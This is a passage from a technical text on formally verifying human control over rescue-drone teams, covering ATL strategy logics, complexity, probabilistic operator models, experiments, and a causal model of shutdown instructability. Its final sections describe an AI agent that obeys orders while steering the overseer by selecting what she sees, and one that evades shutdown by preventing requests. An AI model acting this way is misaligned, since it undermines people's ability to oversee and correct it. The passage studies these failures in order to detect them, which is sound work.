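- For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, the checker searches backwards from the states where φ is true, as it does for EF, but adds a state only if A can force the next state into the set.
- For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, it starts with the same states and removes every state from which A can't force the game to stay in the set, until nothing changes.

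If A contains every player, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F means the same as EF. If A is empty, it means the same as AF.

In the small model, the search for ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩F manual starts with the three "manual" states. It adds "ready, asking", because every step from there gives the commander control, and then it stops. From "ready, watching" she can ask for control, but in the same step the environment can send an intruder or run down the battery. She can therefore guarantee manual control from only four of the nine states, which don't include the starting state, whereas EF manual is true in seven.

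A pass in ATL also holds up better when the system grows. Alur and colleagues point out that a component that can secure a result by itself can still do so inside a larger system, whereas a result that is merely possible may not remain possible. This matters for a rescue team whose members change during the day, provided that newcomers can affect the commander only in ways the model already allowed.

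### Two situations and one screen

So far, the strategy could depend on the exact state of the whole team, including things the commander can't see. Suppose her screen shows "off route" and she has one step to act. The drone may be drifting towards a wall because of a fault, or it may be avoiding another aircraft.

| Situation | Screen | If she takes over | If she leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
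| Drifting | Off route | Safe | Crash |
| Avoiding | Off route | Crash | Safe |

A safe run exists in both situations, so EX safe is true in both. If the commander knew which situation she was in, she could always succeed, so ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩X safe is also true in both under full information. But she doesn't know, so she can only follow a uniform strategy, meaning one that prescribes the same action in both situations. There are only two here, "always take over" and "always leave it alone", and each ends in a crash in one of the situations.

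A checker can still miss this, even if it considers only uniform strategies. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two readings of the operator. On the objective reading, the strategy has to succeed from the current state. "Always take over" works when the drone is drifting, and "always leave it alone" works when it is avoiding, so the formula is true in both states. On the subjective reading, one strategy has to succeed from every state the commander considers possible. No strategy does, so the formula is false. The objective reading even makes it true that she *knows* she has a winning strategy, although she doesn't know which one it is. If a tool uses the objective reading, an engineer can add an earlier state, from which the environment chooses between drifting and avoiding, and check the formula ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩F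 safe there, because a single strategy then has to work in both cases.

The check passes if we add an indicator light that is on when the drone is avoiding an aircraft, and let the commander's part of the model read it. She can then tell the situations apart, which gives her four uniform strategies, and one of them always works: she leaves the drone alone if the light is on and takes over if it is off. If the model also allows the bulb to fail, the check fails again, because "off" could then mean either that the drone is drifting or that it is avoiding an aircraft and the bulb is dead.

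Changing the drone may be better than changing the screen. If the drone refuses manual control while it is avoiding an aircraft, as in D4.1, the commander can always ask for control, and the screen doesn't need a light. A drifting drone will grant her request, and an avoiding drone will refuse it and keep avoiding the aircraft. She can no longer take over during avoidance, but she has a strategy that works in both situations. The strategy still depends on the drone's sensors, because a drone that drifts during a false alarm will refuse her request and crash.

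Whether a person has a winning strategy can also depend on memory. Suppose the light flashes only once, one step before the commander has to act. She has a winning strategy if she remembers the flash, but not if she relies only on the current screen. The easiest fix is to keep the light on until she acts.

### The cost of checking

When the person can't tell some states apart, the checker must choose the same action in all of them, whereas with full information it can choose an action for each state separately. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard method for strategies without memory: guess a uniform strategy (one that follows this same-action rule), delete every transition it would never use, and check that all the remaining paths satisfy the requirement. The guess is the hard part because even 20 different screens with two actions each allow more than a million strategies.

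The amount of computation needed also depends on the logic. In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ applies to a single temporal operator. ATL* also allows combinations of operators, such as ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩G(asking → F manual). This formula requires a single plan that makes every request eventually succeed. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) collects the known results.

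| What the strategy can use | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| Full information, no memory | P | PSPACE |
| Full information, perfect memory | P | 2EXPTIME |
| Partial information, no memory | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Partial information, perfect memory | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For a problem in P, the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Δ₂ᵖ allows the same time plus calls to a solver for guess-and-check problems. PSPACE limits memory to a fixed power of the input's size, but the time may grow exponentially. In 2EXPTIME, the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential, mainly with the length of the formula.

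"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every model. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any computer program, they construct a game in which two partners with different views can stay safe forever exactly when the program never halts. A checker for such games would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

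The proof needs two partners who see different things. For a single commander, a checker can keep track of the set of situations that fit everything she has seen so far. There may be exponentially many such sets, but the number is finite. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that the problem is also decidable for teams with hierarchical observation, where the partners can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. The drone team would qualify if silver's screen showed everything on bronze's, but not if only bronze watches the video and only silver sees the overall plan.

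The table also measures complexity relative to the size of a full list of states, which is impractical to write down for a model with 10³⁸ of them. He and colleagues instead measure it relative to the size of the compact descriptions that tools like MCMAS take as input. With partial information and no memory, the complexity for both ATL and ATL* then rises to the class P^NEXP, in which even checking a guess can take exponential time. Their proof corrects an earlier published result that had put the complexity slightly lower.

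These are worst cases, and tools often do much better. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a checker for ATL\* with full information. With runs limited to a finite length, it checked a model with over three million states in less than an hour and a half. A version that listed the states individually took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. On a scheduling problem with endless runs and six processes, the tool took 21 seconds, while an older extension of MCMAS took almost 17 hours.

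They also modelled two defenders who protect five servers from an attacker and can't see everything the attacker does. Because the exact problem is undecidable, they approximated it by limiting each defender's actions based on the evidence that defender has seen. This rules out some unrealistic reactions, but the choice among the permitted actions can still depend on hidden facts. The commander with the "off route" screen would pass the check under the same approximation, since she may take either action in both situations. The smallest budgets they found for a guaranteed defence, between 10 and 14 units, could therefore be too low.

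Whether the person has a strategy that works can depend on what they know and remember. In *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, Zhang, Song and Chen (2018) tested a game in which workers attack one another's castles. Two workers could bring down all the castles if both had full information and perfect memory, but not if either had to act on partial information without memory.

### Plans short enough to follow

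A uniform strategy can still be useless to a person, because it may be a table with thousands of rows, one for each possible screen. *Natural strategies* are an attempt to describe plans that people could use. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the person follows the first rule whose condition is true. If the conditions depend only on what the person can observe, the plan is uniform. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) applies the idea to voters and measures a plan's complexity by counting the symbols in its conditions, excluding parentheses.

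With a working indicator light, the commander's plan is:

1. If the light is on, leave the drone alone.
2. Otherwise, take over.

"Light" counts as one symbol and "otherwise" as another, so the plan's complexity is 2. The bounded operator ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩≤k requires a plan of complexity k or less. The check passes for k = 2 and fails for k = 1, because a plan of complexity 1 can only prescribe the same action every time.

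Now replace the light with two lamps, a and b, and suppose the drone is avoiding an aircraft exactly when one of them is on. The screen carries the same information, and an ordinary check for a uniform strategy still passes. But the shortest plan, if conditions can use only "and", "or" and "not", is now:

1. If a and b are on, take over.
2. If a is on, leave the drone alone.
3. If b is on, leave the drone alone.
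4. Otherwise, take over.

This has complexity 6, so a limit of 5 would rule out the two-lamp display and allow the single light. A designer could use such a limit to compare screens before building them.

Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024), in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, built the first tool for these checks. It generates the shortest plans first, prunes the model to fit each plan, and checks what is left. The tool takes longest when no plan works, because it has to try every plan up to the limit k. They therefore recommend first running an ordinary ATL check, which can show that no strategy of any length exists. For one person, k should stay at 10 or below to keep the run time acceptable.

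They also justify the limit of 10 by saying that people would struggle to keep track of more than 10 rules. But k counts symbols rather than rules. By their own count, a three-rule plan for buying coffee from a machine has complexity 13, which is over the limit even though most people can carry it out. Malvone accepts that counting symbols may not be the best measure. Only tests on people can show which plans they can carry out under pressure.

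Language models may help with the search for a strategy. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose plans and a conventional checker test them. The combination reached 92% accuracy on their benchmark and scaled to models with 50 states, groups of 11 agents and a limit of k = 100. The checker certifies every plan it accepts, so a "yes" is as reliable as the model of the team, but a "no" is less reliable because the language model may have failed to propose a plan that works.

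*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) makes the rules more realistic by adding uncertain perceptions and a budget that actions use up. A rule could then tell an agent to ask the commander for confirmation when its confidence is low and interrupting her uses little of the budget.

### What remains after delegation

A commander who has a winning plan may no longer have one after she hands some of her powers to an agent. *Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (Guelev, 2014) adds an operator for splitting one player into several, who together have exactly the original player's powers. In Guelev's example, one person can unlock something and another can't. If we treat the key as a separate player, the first person can no longer unlock it without the key, and the second person can unlock it with the key.

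Suppose the commander gives a monitoring program the power to take over a drone and keeps her other powers. If the light works, she and the program can together save the drone in both situations. By herself she can only leave it alone, so she can no longer save a drifting drone. Its rescue now depends on the program, which may not cooperate, since Guelev allows the new players to pursue their own goals.

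A power can also be split so that neither side can use it alone. If the program has to confirm each takeover, the commander can prevent a takeover but can't bring one about on her own. The formula ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩X safe then fails for a drifting drone, just as it does when she gives the power away completely, even though the confirmation step may look like an extra safety check on a power she still has.

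Guelev's operator replaces the original player, so it doesn't cover taking a power back. The engineer can add a "recall" action to the model and require that, after any handover, she can always regain the power in the next step:

AG(delegated → ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩X ¬delegated).

Recalling the power still takes a step, so it won't save a drone that will hit the wall unless somebody takes over in the current step. Guelev's checking method shows that the problem is decidable, but the method is far too slow to use. For one planned handover, it is simpler to model the system as it will be after the handover and check what the commander can still ensure.

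### Is the drone really an adversary?

ATL assumes that everyone outside the group may do the worst thing available. If a drone may refuse a request, the person's strategy has to work even if the drone refuses every time, including when refusal does the most damage. Real drones don't deliberately choose the most harmful action, so a design could fail this check and still work well in practice.

Zhang and colleagues add that the standard meaning of the operator makes outsiders stronger than they are. Even when the checker limits the commander to what she can see, it lets outsiders act with full information and perfect memory. A pass is conclusive, but a failure may only mean that the outsiders used knowledge they don't have. They propose specifying each member's information and memory in the model, so these limits apply whichever group the formula mentions.

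One can also assume that agents follow their stated rules. The small model already does this for the drone, which has only one action in each state. That leaves the environment, which can keep an intruder nearby forever. A fairness condition would exclude this, but ATL* can also put the assumption into the formula itself:

⟨⟨commander⟩⟩(GF ¬emergency → F(manual ∨ low)).

The commander can meet this requirement by asking for control and waiting. The engineer has to make sure that the commander can't satisfy a formula like this by making its assumption false, for example by flying so close to other aircraft that the emergency never ends. The commander can't do this in the small model, because nothing she does there affects the intruder.

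If the drones run identical software, we can also reasonably assume that they follow the same strategy. ATL can't express this, but *Strategy Logic* can, because it names strategies and assigns them to particular players. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) shows that the computation needed to check the full logic can exceed any fixed stack of exponentials, although a useful part of it is no harder to check than ATL*. The commander may also not know which of two software versions a drone is running. *Capacity ATL* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2023) defines a logic for such cases but gives no method for checking it. In this logic, each player secretly has one of several sets of abilities and keeps it throughout. The commander's plan has to work against every version, but it can include watching the drone to find out which version it is running.

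Assuming that the drone behaves well is reasonable for routine work such as sharing out routes, but much less convincing for a manual override, because an override that works only when the drone follows its rules fails in many of the cases it is meant for. A sensible compromise would be to treat the drone's decision-making software as an adversary when checking the override, and assume only that a simpler part, such as the radio link and the switch to manual control, works as designed.

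The other reply is to use probabilities. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) combines a limit on a plan's complexity with a threshold for how likely it is to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that when the screen shows "off route" the drone is avoiding an aircraft 90% of the time and drifting 10% of the time. Without a light, "always leave it alone" succeeds 90% of the time. With a light that always stays off when the drone is drifting and comes on 98% of the time when it is avoiding an aircraft, the two-rule plan succeeds 98.2% of the time. The adversarial check still fails because the plan fails in the other 1.8% of cases.

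The design without the light would pass a 90% success threshold, but the commander's plan for meeting it is never to touch the controls. A drone with no override would succeed just as often. To measure what the commander contributes, the engineer should subtract the success rate without her from the rate with her. The difference is zero without the light and 8.2 percentage points with it.

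## Checking whether real people can use the control they have

The commander's two-rule plan (leave the drone alone if the light is on, otherwise take over) succeeded 98.2% of the time, but only because the model's commander immediately sees the light and acts on it. A real commander may be looking at another screen or be nine hours into a shift. To account for distraction and fatigue, an engineer replaces some of the free choices in the model with probabilities.

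The result is a Markov chain, which lists the possible next states from each state and the probability of each. The model represents attention as the probability that the commander notices a problem in a given second. Workload can be a variable, "low" or "high", that determines which probabilities apply. Fatigue can be a count of completed tasks that lowers her accuracy once it passes a threshold, and delay is the number of steps between a command and its effect. If the drone or the weather can behave in several ways with no assigned probabilities, the model is a Markov decision process, and the checker finds the best and worst results across those possibilities.

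With steps of one second, the requirement "with probability at least 0.95 the drone is safe within ten seconds" becomes

P≥0.95 [F≤10 safe].

The checker adds up the probabilities of all runs that reach "safe" within ten steps and checks that the total is at least 0.95. If free choices remain, the total must reach 0.95 even with the worst choices. The formula also counts a run as a success if the drone is safe after six seconds but hits a wall after nine, so the engineer needs a second requirement that the drone stays safe.

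### Three steps to a rescue

Suppose a drone is drifting towards a wall and only the commander can save it. With invented figures, she notices in time to respond with probability 0.9. If she notices, she decides correctly with probability 0.9, and if she decides correctly, she acts in time with probability 0.8. The drone is then safe with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

The result misses the requirement by a wide margin, although none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. Multiplying the figures is correct if the steps are independent, or if the engineer measured each step only in cases where the earlier ones had succeeded.

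| Change | Probability that the drone is safe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.648 |
| She always notices | 0.72 |
| She always decides correctly | 0.72 |
| She always acts in time | 0.81 |
| She always notices and always acts in time | 0.90 |
| Each step succeeds 98.3% of the time | 0.95 |

Speeding up the action step helps most, because that step fails most often. A bigger button or a shorter handover would be a better first change than a brighter warning light. But perfecting any two steps isn't enough, because the third would still have only a 0.8 or 0.9 probability of success.

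A fallback may be more realistic than a nearly perfect commander. If the drone brakes by itself whenever she fails, and this works 86% of the time, the total rises to just over 95%. This assumes a wrong command doesn't cancel the braking. If it does, and she gives wrong commands as quickly as right ones, she cancels it in 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 7.2% of cases. Even with a perfect fallback, the total would then be only 92.8%, so the team would also have to improve her decisions or let the drone refuse some commands.

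Fatigue can make the steps fail together. Suppose the commander is fresh for half of her shift, when her three figures are 1, 1 and 0.95, and tired for the other half, when they are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.65. The averages are still 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. She saves the drone 68.3% of the time overall, slightly more than before, but only 41.6% of the time when she is tired. Requiring 0.95 in every condition in which she is allowed to work would be safer than requiring it on average.

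Nobody will know these probabilities exactly, so the engineer should check a range. If each of the original figures could be 0.05 too high or too low, the result lies between 0.54 and 0.77. The design fails throughout that range, so errors of this size don't change the verdict.

### One commander and several drones

Now suppose the commander watches several drones in turn. With only one drone, she has a 25% chance each second of noticing that it is in trouble, and she must notice within eight seconds. Her chance of noticing in time is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.9, as before. With n drones, each gets an equal share of her attention, so her chance per second of noticing that a particular drone is in trouble falls to 25% divided by n.

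| Drones | She notices within eight seconds | The drone in trouble is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

These figures are optimistic because they leave the other two steps unchanged, when a commander who notices later also has less time to act. Adding drones also changes which repair is best, because the weakest step is acting in time with one drone but noticing with three. An alarm that restored the chance of noticing to its original 0.9 would raise the result for three drones from 0.36 to 0.65.

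The alarm doesn't help when two drones need her attention at once. If each drone has a 5% chance of needing her attention in any given minute, and each problem takes her a minute, two or more will need it in 0.25% of minutes with two drones, 2.3% with five and 8.6% with ten. This calculation assumes the problems are independent, but a gust of wind can disturb the whole fleet at once, so it will underestimate how often she has to choose between drones.

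Robotics researchers often use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can run. They divide the time a robot can work without attention by the time each intervention takes, and add one. If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and an intervention takes 15, fan-out is five. But a commander with five such drones is always busy. If one starts to drift just after she turns to another, it may wait 15 seconds for her attention, which is too long if it needs help within ten. Fan-out estimates how many drones one person can keep running in routine work, and the number she can rescue in time is likely to be smaller.

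*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) reports that a surveillance mission with a single drone required at least two people, one to fly it and one to steer the camera and interpret the pictures. Research on one person controlling several robots is hard to apply to a disaster. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) notes that a 2014 review of multi-robot control, by Chen and Barnes, drew its findings from controlled laboratory settings. A 2022 review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, by O'Neill and colleagues, also found that most took place in laboratories. A team that wants to give one commander five drones should therefore test that number with its own screens and the kinds of emergencies it faces.

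### A drone operator who gets tired

Feng and colleagues modelled an operator and a drone that photographs six places along a road network. The drone mostly flies itself, and the operator steers the camera. If a picture is bad, she has the drone circle so she can retake it. At three of the six places, she also chooses the next road. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

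The drone's part of the model has 63 states: six places, eight angles of approach to each, and nine points on the roads. The operator's part records whether her workload is low or high, each with probability one half, and counts her camera tasks. Her accuracy after k tasks is

p(k) = p(0) if k < T, and f × p(0) if k ≥ T,

where T is the number of tasks after which she is tired, and f is the fraction of her accuracy that remains. In the main example, she starts with an accuracy of 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. After ten tasks, f = 0.7 reduces these to 0.63 and 0.56. Together, the two parts generally have about 60,000 states.

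The numbers are fictional, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, but the trends come from research on human performance. In one study of people watching for rare signals, response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of the initial rate. The model represents this gradual decline as a single drop.

The researchers had the checker PRISM find the plan with the lowest expected time, fuel use or number of visits to restricted zones, rather than answer a yes-or-no question. On a mission to three of the places, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered a restricted zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely took at least 1,040 time units. The operator can see the possible trade-offs between time and zone visits and choose one, and the tool then produces a matching plan.

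The best plan also depends on the operator. For an operator who always avoids restricted zones, the plan with the lowest fuel use needed eight units. For one who tends to choose the roads through them, the plan needed only five but crossed a zone. These plans adapt the drone to the operator's habits, including bad ones. If an operator takes the dangerous road because she doesn't recognise the danger, a warning would be better than a plan that relies on her mistake.

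The operator's choice of roads affected the results most, and fatigue seemed to matter less than her initial accuracy. The times in the model help explain this. A circle takes 10 time units and a stretch of road takes 60. If workload varies independently between attempts, her average accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.595 when she is tired, so she needs about half an extra circle for each usable picture. Fatigue therefore adds about five time units per picture, while one bad turn can add far more. If the task were to stop a drone before it hit a wall, the same fall in accuracy would matter much more.

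In a second version, the operator can choose any road, without fixed probabilities, and the drone's plan has to work even if she makes the worst choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), a review of these methods, uses this drone to illustrate stochastic games, in which the players control different states and chance also affects what happens. Feng and colleagues added a probability that she leaves the choice of road to the drone. The more often she left it to the drone, the faster the drone finished. If she never did, the three-place mission took around 3,500 time units.

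This finding doesn't show that operators should delegate more. In the model, the operator always makes the worst possible choice and the drone always makes the best, so moving choices from her to the drone can only improve the result. The model also leaves out any benefit from her intervening, for example when she sees a storm ahead. The researchers use the worst case to avoid restricting what the operator may do, not because they believe operators are adversaries.

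They also suggest a compromise between fixed probabilities and the worst case, in which the engineer specifies a range of operator behaviour and the plan must work across that range. Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) uses a fairness condition to rule out an operator who keeps asking for a better picture forever. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) allows for uncertainty about how the operator weighs time against risk.

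Feng and colleagues' model doesn't cover whether the operator could take control in an emergency. It leaves out her response time and the chance that she loses track of the situation, both of which they list as future work. It also assumes that the drone carries out whatever she asks. A verifier could combine their treatment of workload and fatigue with the small model's guard on manual control, then check the ten-second requirement.

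### A copilot that waits for an answer

Another approach is to write down what the person must do and prove that the team is safe if she does it. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, applied this approach to an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the satellite positioning. The copilot compares it with two other position sensors, tells the pilot which sensor seems unreliable, and recommends another. In another scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, so the pilot aborts the landing and the copilot proposes alternatives. The pilot makes the final decision in both scenarios.

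In the model, each team member has a list of guarantees. The pilot guarantees to reply "agree" or "disagree" one step after every message about an unreliable sensor. The copilot guarantees to keep the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and a reliable one is available. The researchers used guarantees like these to prove nine properties of the team. One is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the fault has just appeared, or there was no reliable alternative one step earlier.

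Suppose the pilot is talking to air traffic control and doesn't reply. The copilot isn't allowed to switch sensors without her agreement, so the aircraft keeps using the faulty one. If another sensor was working, none of the three exceptions applies from the next step on, and the property is false. The proof is still correct, because it covers only pilots who reply. In effect, silence counts as disagreement, although the pilot may never have seen the message. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can really place requirements on a human, and they leave late and missing replies to future work.

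An engineer could have the copilot repeat the message, or have it switch sensors by itself after a few seconds and let the pilot reverse the change. The second option protects a busy pilot but gives the software more authority, so it is safe only if the copilot is usually right about the sensors. The interface can enforce some of the pilot's other guarantees, such as by greying out the command to abort a landing when the aircraft isn't landing, but it can't force her to read a message before she answers it.

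A pilot who agrees with every message would fully meet the reply requirement. That would be dangerous combined with one of the nine errors the researchers found, in which the copilot recommended switching sensors without checking whether the new one was reliable. In two other errors, the copilot missed the pilot's response, once when she agreed or disagreed about a sensor and once when she made her selection after an aborted landing. These two are probably the study's most useful findings about human control, because a pilot doesn't have the final say in practice if the software misses her answer.

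The researchers also translated the copilot's actual rules into the language of a second model checker. Some requirements didn't carry over exactly because the program didn't represent a "recommended sensor", so they checked the closest equivalents. The copilot in the proof about the team therefore differs slightly from the one in the program check. In simulation, delays between the copilot and the rest of the software made it repeat operations. The researchers fixed this by having it keep track of commands that hadn't yet taken effect.

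### Which human traits have usable models

Some traits of real pilots and commanders are much easier to model than others. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish formal models, which support proofs, from simulation models, which show only what happens in the simulated cases.

| Trait | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Steps of a task, and errors in them | Several formal models; one handles both time and probability |
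| Confusion about which mode the machine is in | Formal models, but it is hard to find out what a real operator believes |
| Beliefs | Two formal models, neither with time or probability |
| Workload | One formal model with timing, for air traffic control; another without verification results |
| Situation awareness and trust | Simulation models only |
| Vigilance, boredom and complacency | Descriptions and experiments, but no formal models |

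For the drone team, the models of task errors are probably the most useful. Unlike the small model, they can represent a commander who skips a step or does two in the wrong order. The belief models cover cases where she has the right information but doesn't believe it. Researchers used one to analyse the crash of Air France flight 447, and reproduced the investigators' conclusion that the pilots had stopped believing what their displays showed.

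The knowledge operator K in MCMAS is a poor substitute for such models. Under K, a person knows every logical consequence of what she knows, however tired she is. A check with K can show that her screen contains enough information to work out that the drone is in danger, but not that she would work it out in ten seconds.

Only one of the formal models in the survey's summary handles probability, although Wang and Pinto list a drone-operator model like the one by Feng and colleagues among the simulation models. The shortage of probabilistic formal models matters because attention and fatigue affect how often people make mistakes more than which mistakes they can make. An engineer can put a probability of 0.9 into a model without a theory of attention, but still needs a source for that number.

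### Measuring control in experiments

The numbers have to come from experiments, which can measure either what people do or how much control they feel they have. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36 steered a simulated car past slower traffic on a two-way road. Software controlled the speed and helped with the steering. In every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

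Each driver did four trials with each of two kinds of steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software both apply force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the software gives up the steering when the driver pushes hard enough, and gradually takes it back after the driver has let go for more than a second. After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether the car understood them, and how responsible they felt, among other things.

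Drivers reacted more slowly under traded control than under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also came closer to a collision, with 0.35 standard deviations less time remaining, and pushed harder on the wheel. The study counted more takeovers under shared control, but that result is hard to interpret because a takeover was defined differently in each mode.

The ratings were a poor guide to this behaviour. Only one of the 15 predicted links between the two held. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, perhaps because a late correction is larger and more noticeable. A verifier who relied on questionnaires could therefore prefer a design in which people feel in control but respond too late.

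George and colleagues call their results preliminary because the drivers were few and had similar backgrounds. Another reason not to copy the reaction times into a model is that the researchers had warned the drivers that the software might fail, and it then failed in every automated trial. On a real road, a driver might drive for months before the first failure, and would probably be paying less attention when it came.

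*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) tested whether explanations help people intervene. Seventy-two participants each worked with two software agents in simulated burning buildings. The agents rated how morally sensitive each decision was, from 0 to 6. The more autonomous agent handed the participant only decisions rated above 5, while the other handed over those rated above 3.5. Participants could always take over a decision or return it to the agent. One group received no extra explanation, another saw which features had produced the rating, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

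People who saw the consequences took decisions away from the agents more often. With the more autonomous agent, they did so more often as the rating rose above about 4.1, while the other groups showed no such trend. This is a desirable effect for an explanation, because it prompted people to step in where the stakes were higher.

Verhagen also calculated a score for meaningful human control. The score is the lowest of five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how much control people felt they had, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the agent, how often they intervened correctly, and how responsible they felt. Scores were higher with the less autonomous agent (an average rank of 79 against 66 among the 144 scores), but the explanations made no clear difference. Poor understanding of the agent was the most common reason for a low score.

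Whether an intervention counted as "correct" depended on a threshold of 4.2, the point at which people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with the agent deciding. A participant with good reasons to disagree with the survey would therefore lose points. The score is also only the lowest of the measures, so it doesn't show how many are low. In an example Verhagen gives on a different scale, an overloaded operator scores 0 because of one measure, and an inexperienced operator scores 2 because of three. The overloaded operator looks worse but may need only a quieter screen, while the other needs training. The score is not a probability of success either. Applying the same rule to the three steps in the wall example would give the commander 0.8, although she saves the drone only 65% of the time.

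Perhaps the most worrying result is that only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the two agents, even though one handed 71% of the decisions to people and the other 19%. A commander who doesn't notice that the software has started making most of the decisions is unlikely to take any of them back, even if the override works.

Verhagen's proposed measures are more useful than the combined score for getting figures for a probabilistic model. They include pausing a simulation at random moments to ask what the operator knows, and counting how often the operator steps in when the software keeps a decision it should have handed over. Interviews afterwards can show whether the operator missed a case because of overload or because it didn't seem morally sensitive. The drone team could use the same approach to count separately how often the operator notices, decides and acts.

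To be 95% confident that a commander succeeds in at least 95% of emergencies, testers would have to see her handle 59 independent emergencies without a failure. She shouldn't know when they are coming, and some should come at the end of a long shift, with as many drones on her screen as she will have in the field.

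## Checking that agents obey without steering the person in charge

A commander who handles 59 test emergencies without a failure may still be reacting to pictures that software chose for her. Suppose the planning agent scores better when drones stay in the air, and it also selects the images she sees. If it leaves out an image that shows a power line, she has no reason to call the drone back. The drones would still pass a check on whether they obey her, because every order she gives takes effect.

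An agent can follow every order and still decide the outcome by shaping what the person in charge sees or wants. To detect this, the verifier needs to model both the causes and the effects of that person's orders.

### A causal model of shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, provide such a model for one simple order, a request to shut down. It contains a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

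- D₁ is the agent's first decision, which can influence the person's request. Choosing which images to show her is an example.
- H is the request. H = 0 means "shut down" and H = 1 means "carry on".
- D₂ is the agent's second decision, usually whether to comply.
- S records what happens. S = 0 means that the agent and any sub-agents have shut down.
- U is the person's utility, a number for how good the result is for her, with zero as a neutral level.

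Separating D₂ from S allows for an agent that tries to stop but can't, because it has handed its work to a program that keeps running.

A causal intervention, written do(H = 0), forces H to be 0 regardless of what would normally determine it, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Below, U₀ is the utility the person would get if an intervention shut the agent down, and "info" is everything that her request can depend on. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

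| Condition | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | P(S = 0 given do(H = 0)) = 1 | If she asks for shutdown, for whatever reason, the agent shuts down |
| Vigilance | If E[U given info] < E[U₀ given info], then H = 0 | She asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse on average |
| Caution | E[U₀] ≥ 0 | Shutting down is not a loss on average |

Without the intervention in the obedience formula, an agent that would ignore requests could satisfy the formula by making sure nobody ever makes one. Carey and Everitt call a policy "weakly" instructable if it is vigilant and cautious but obeys only the requests that are actually made. An ordinary model checker can test the stronger form of obedience, which also covers requests that are never made, if the model lets the commander ask at any moment. Vigilance is harder to check because it depends on probabilities, utilities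 and what is on the commander's screen.

For a drone, "shut down" would have to mean something like "abandon the task and land somewhere safe", which it could do while still avoiding an intruder. If the request were for manual control, the rule in D4.1 would violate obedience by design. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests avoiding this by requiring the right response only in specified circumstances. It also drops an earlier rule that an agent must not try to cause shutdown requests. That seems right for a rescue team, because the earlier rule would forbid a drone from reporting its own cracked rotor to get itself grounded.

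### Why the three conditions are enough

Together, the conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least zero. The proof, slightly rearranged, has one case for each situation she might be in, given her information.

1. If she asks for shutdown, obedience means that the agent shuts down, so she gets U₀.
2. If she doesn't ask, vigilance means that carrying on is at least as good on average, so E[U given info] ≥ E[U₀ given info].
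3. In every situation, then, she does at least as well on average as she would under shutdown. Averaging over the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀].
4. Caution says that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Without caution, the proof stops at the third step, which shows only that the person in charge is no worse off than if the agent had shut down. This guarantee offers little protection if the agent has made shutting down disastrous.

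### The chatbot that does the opposite

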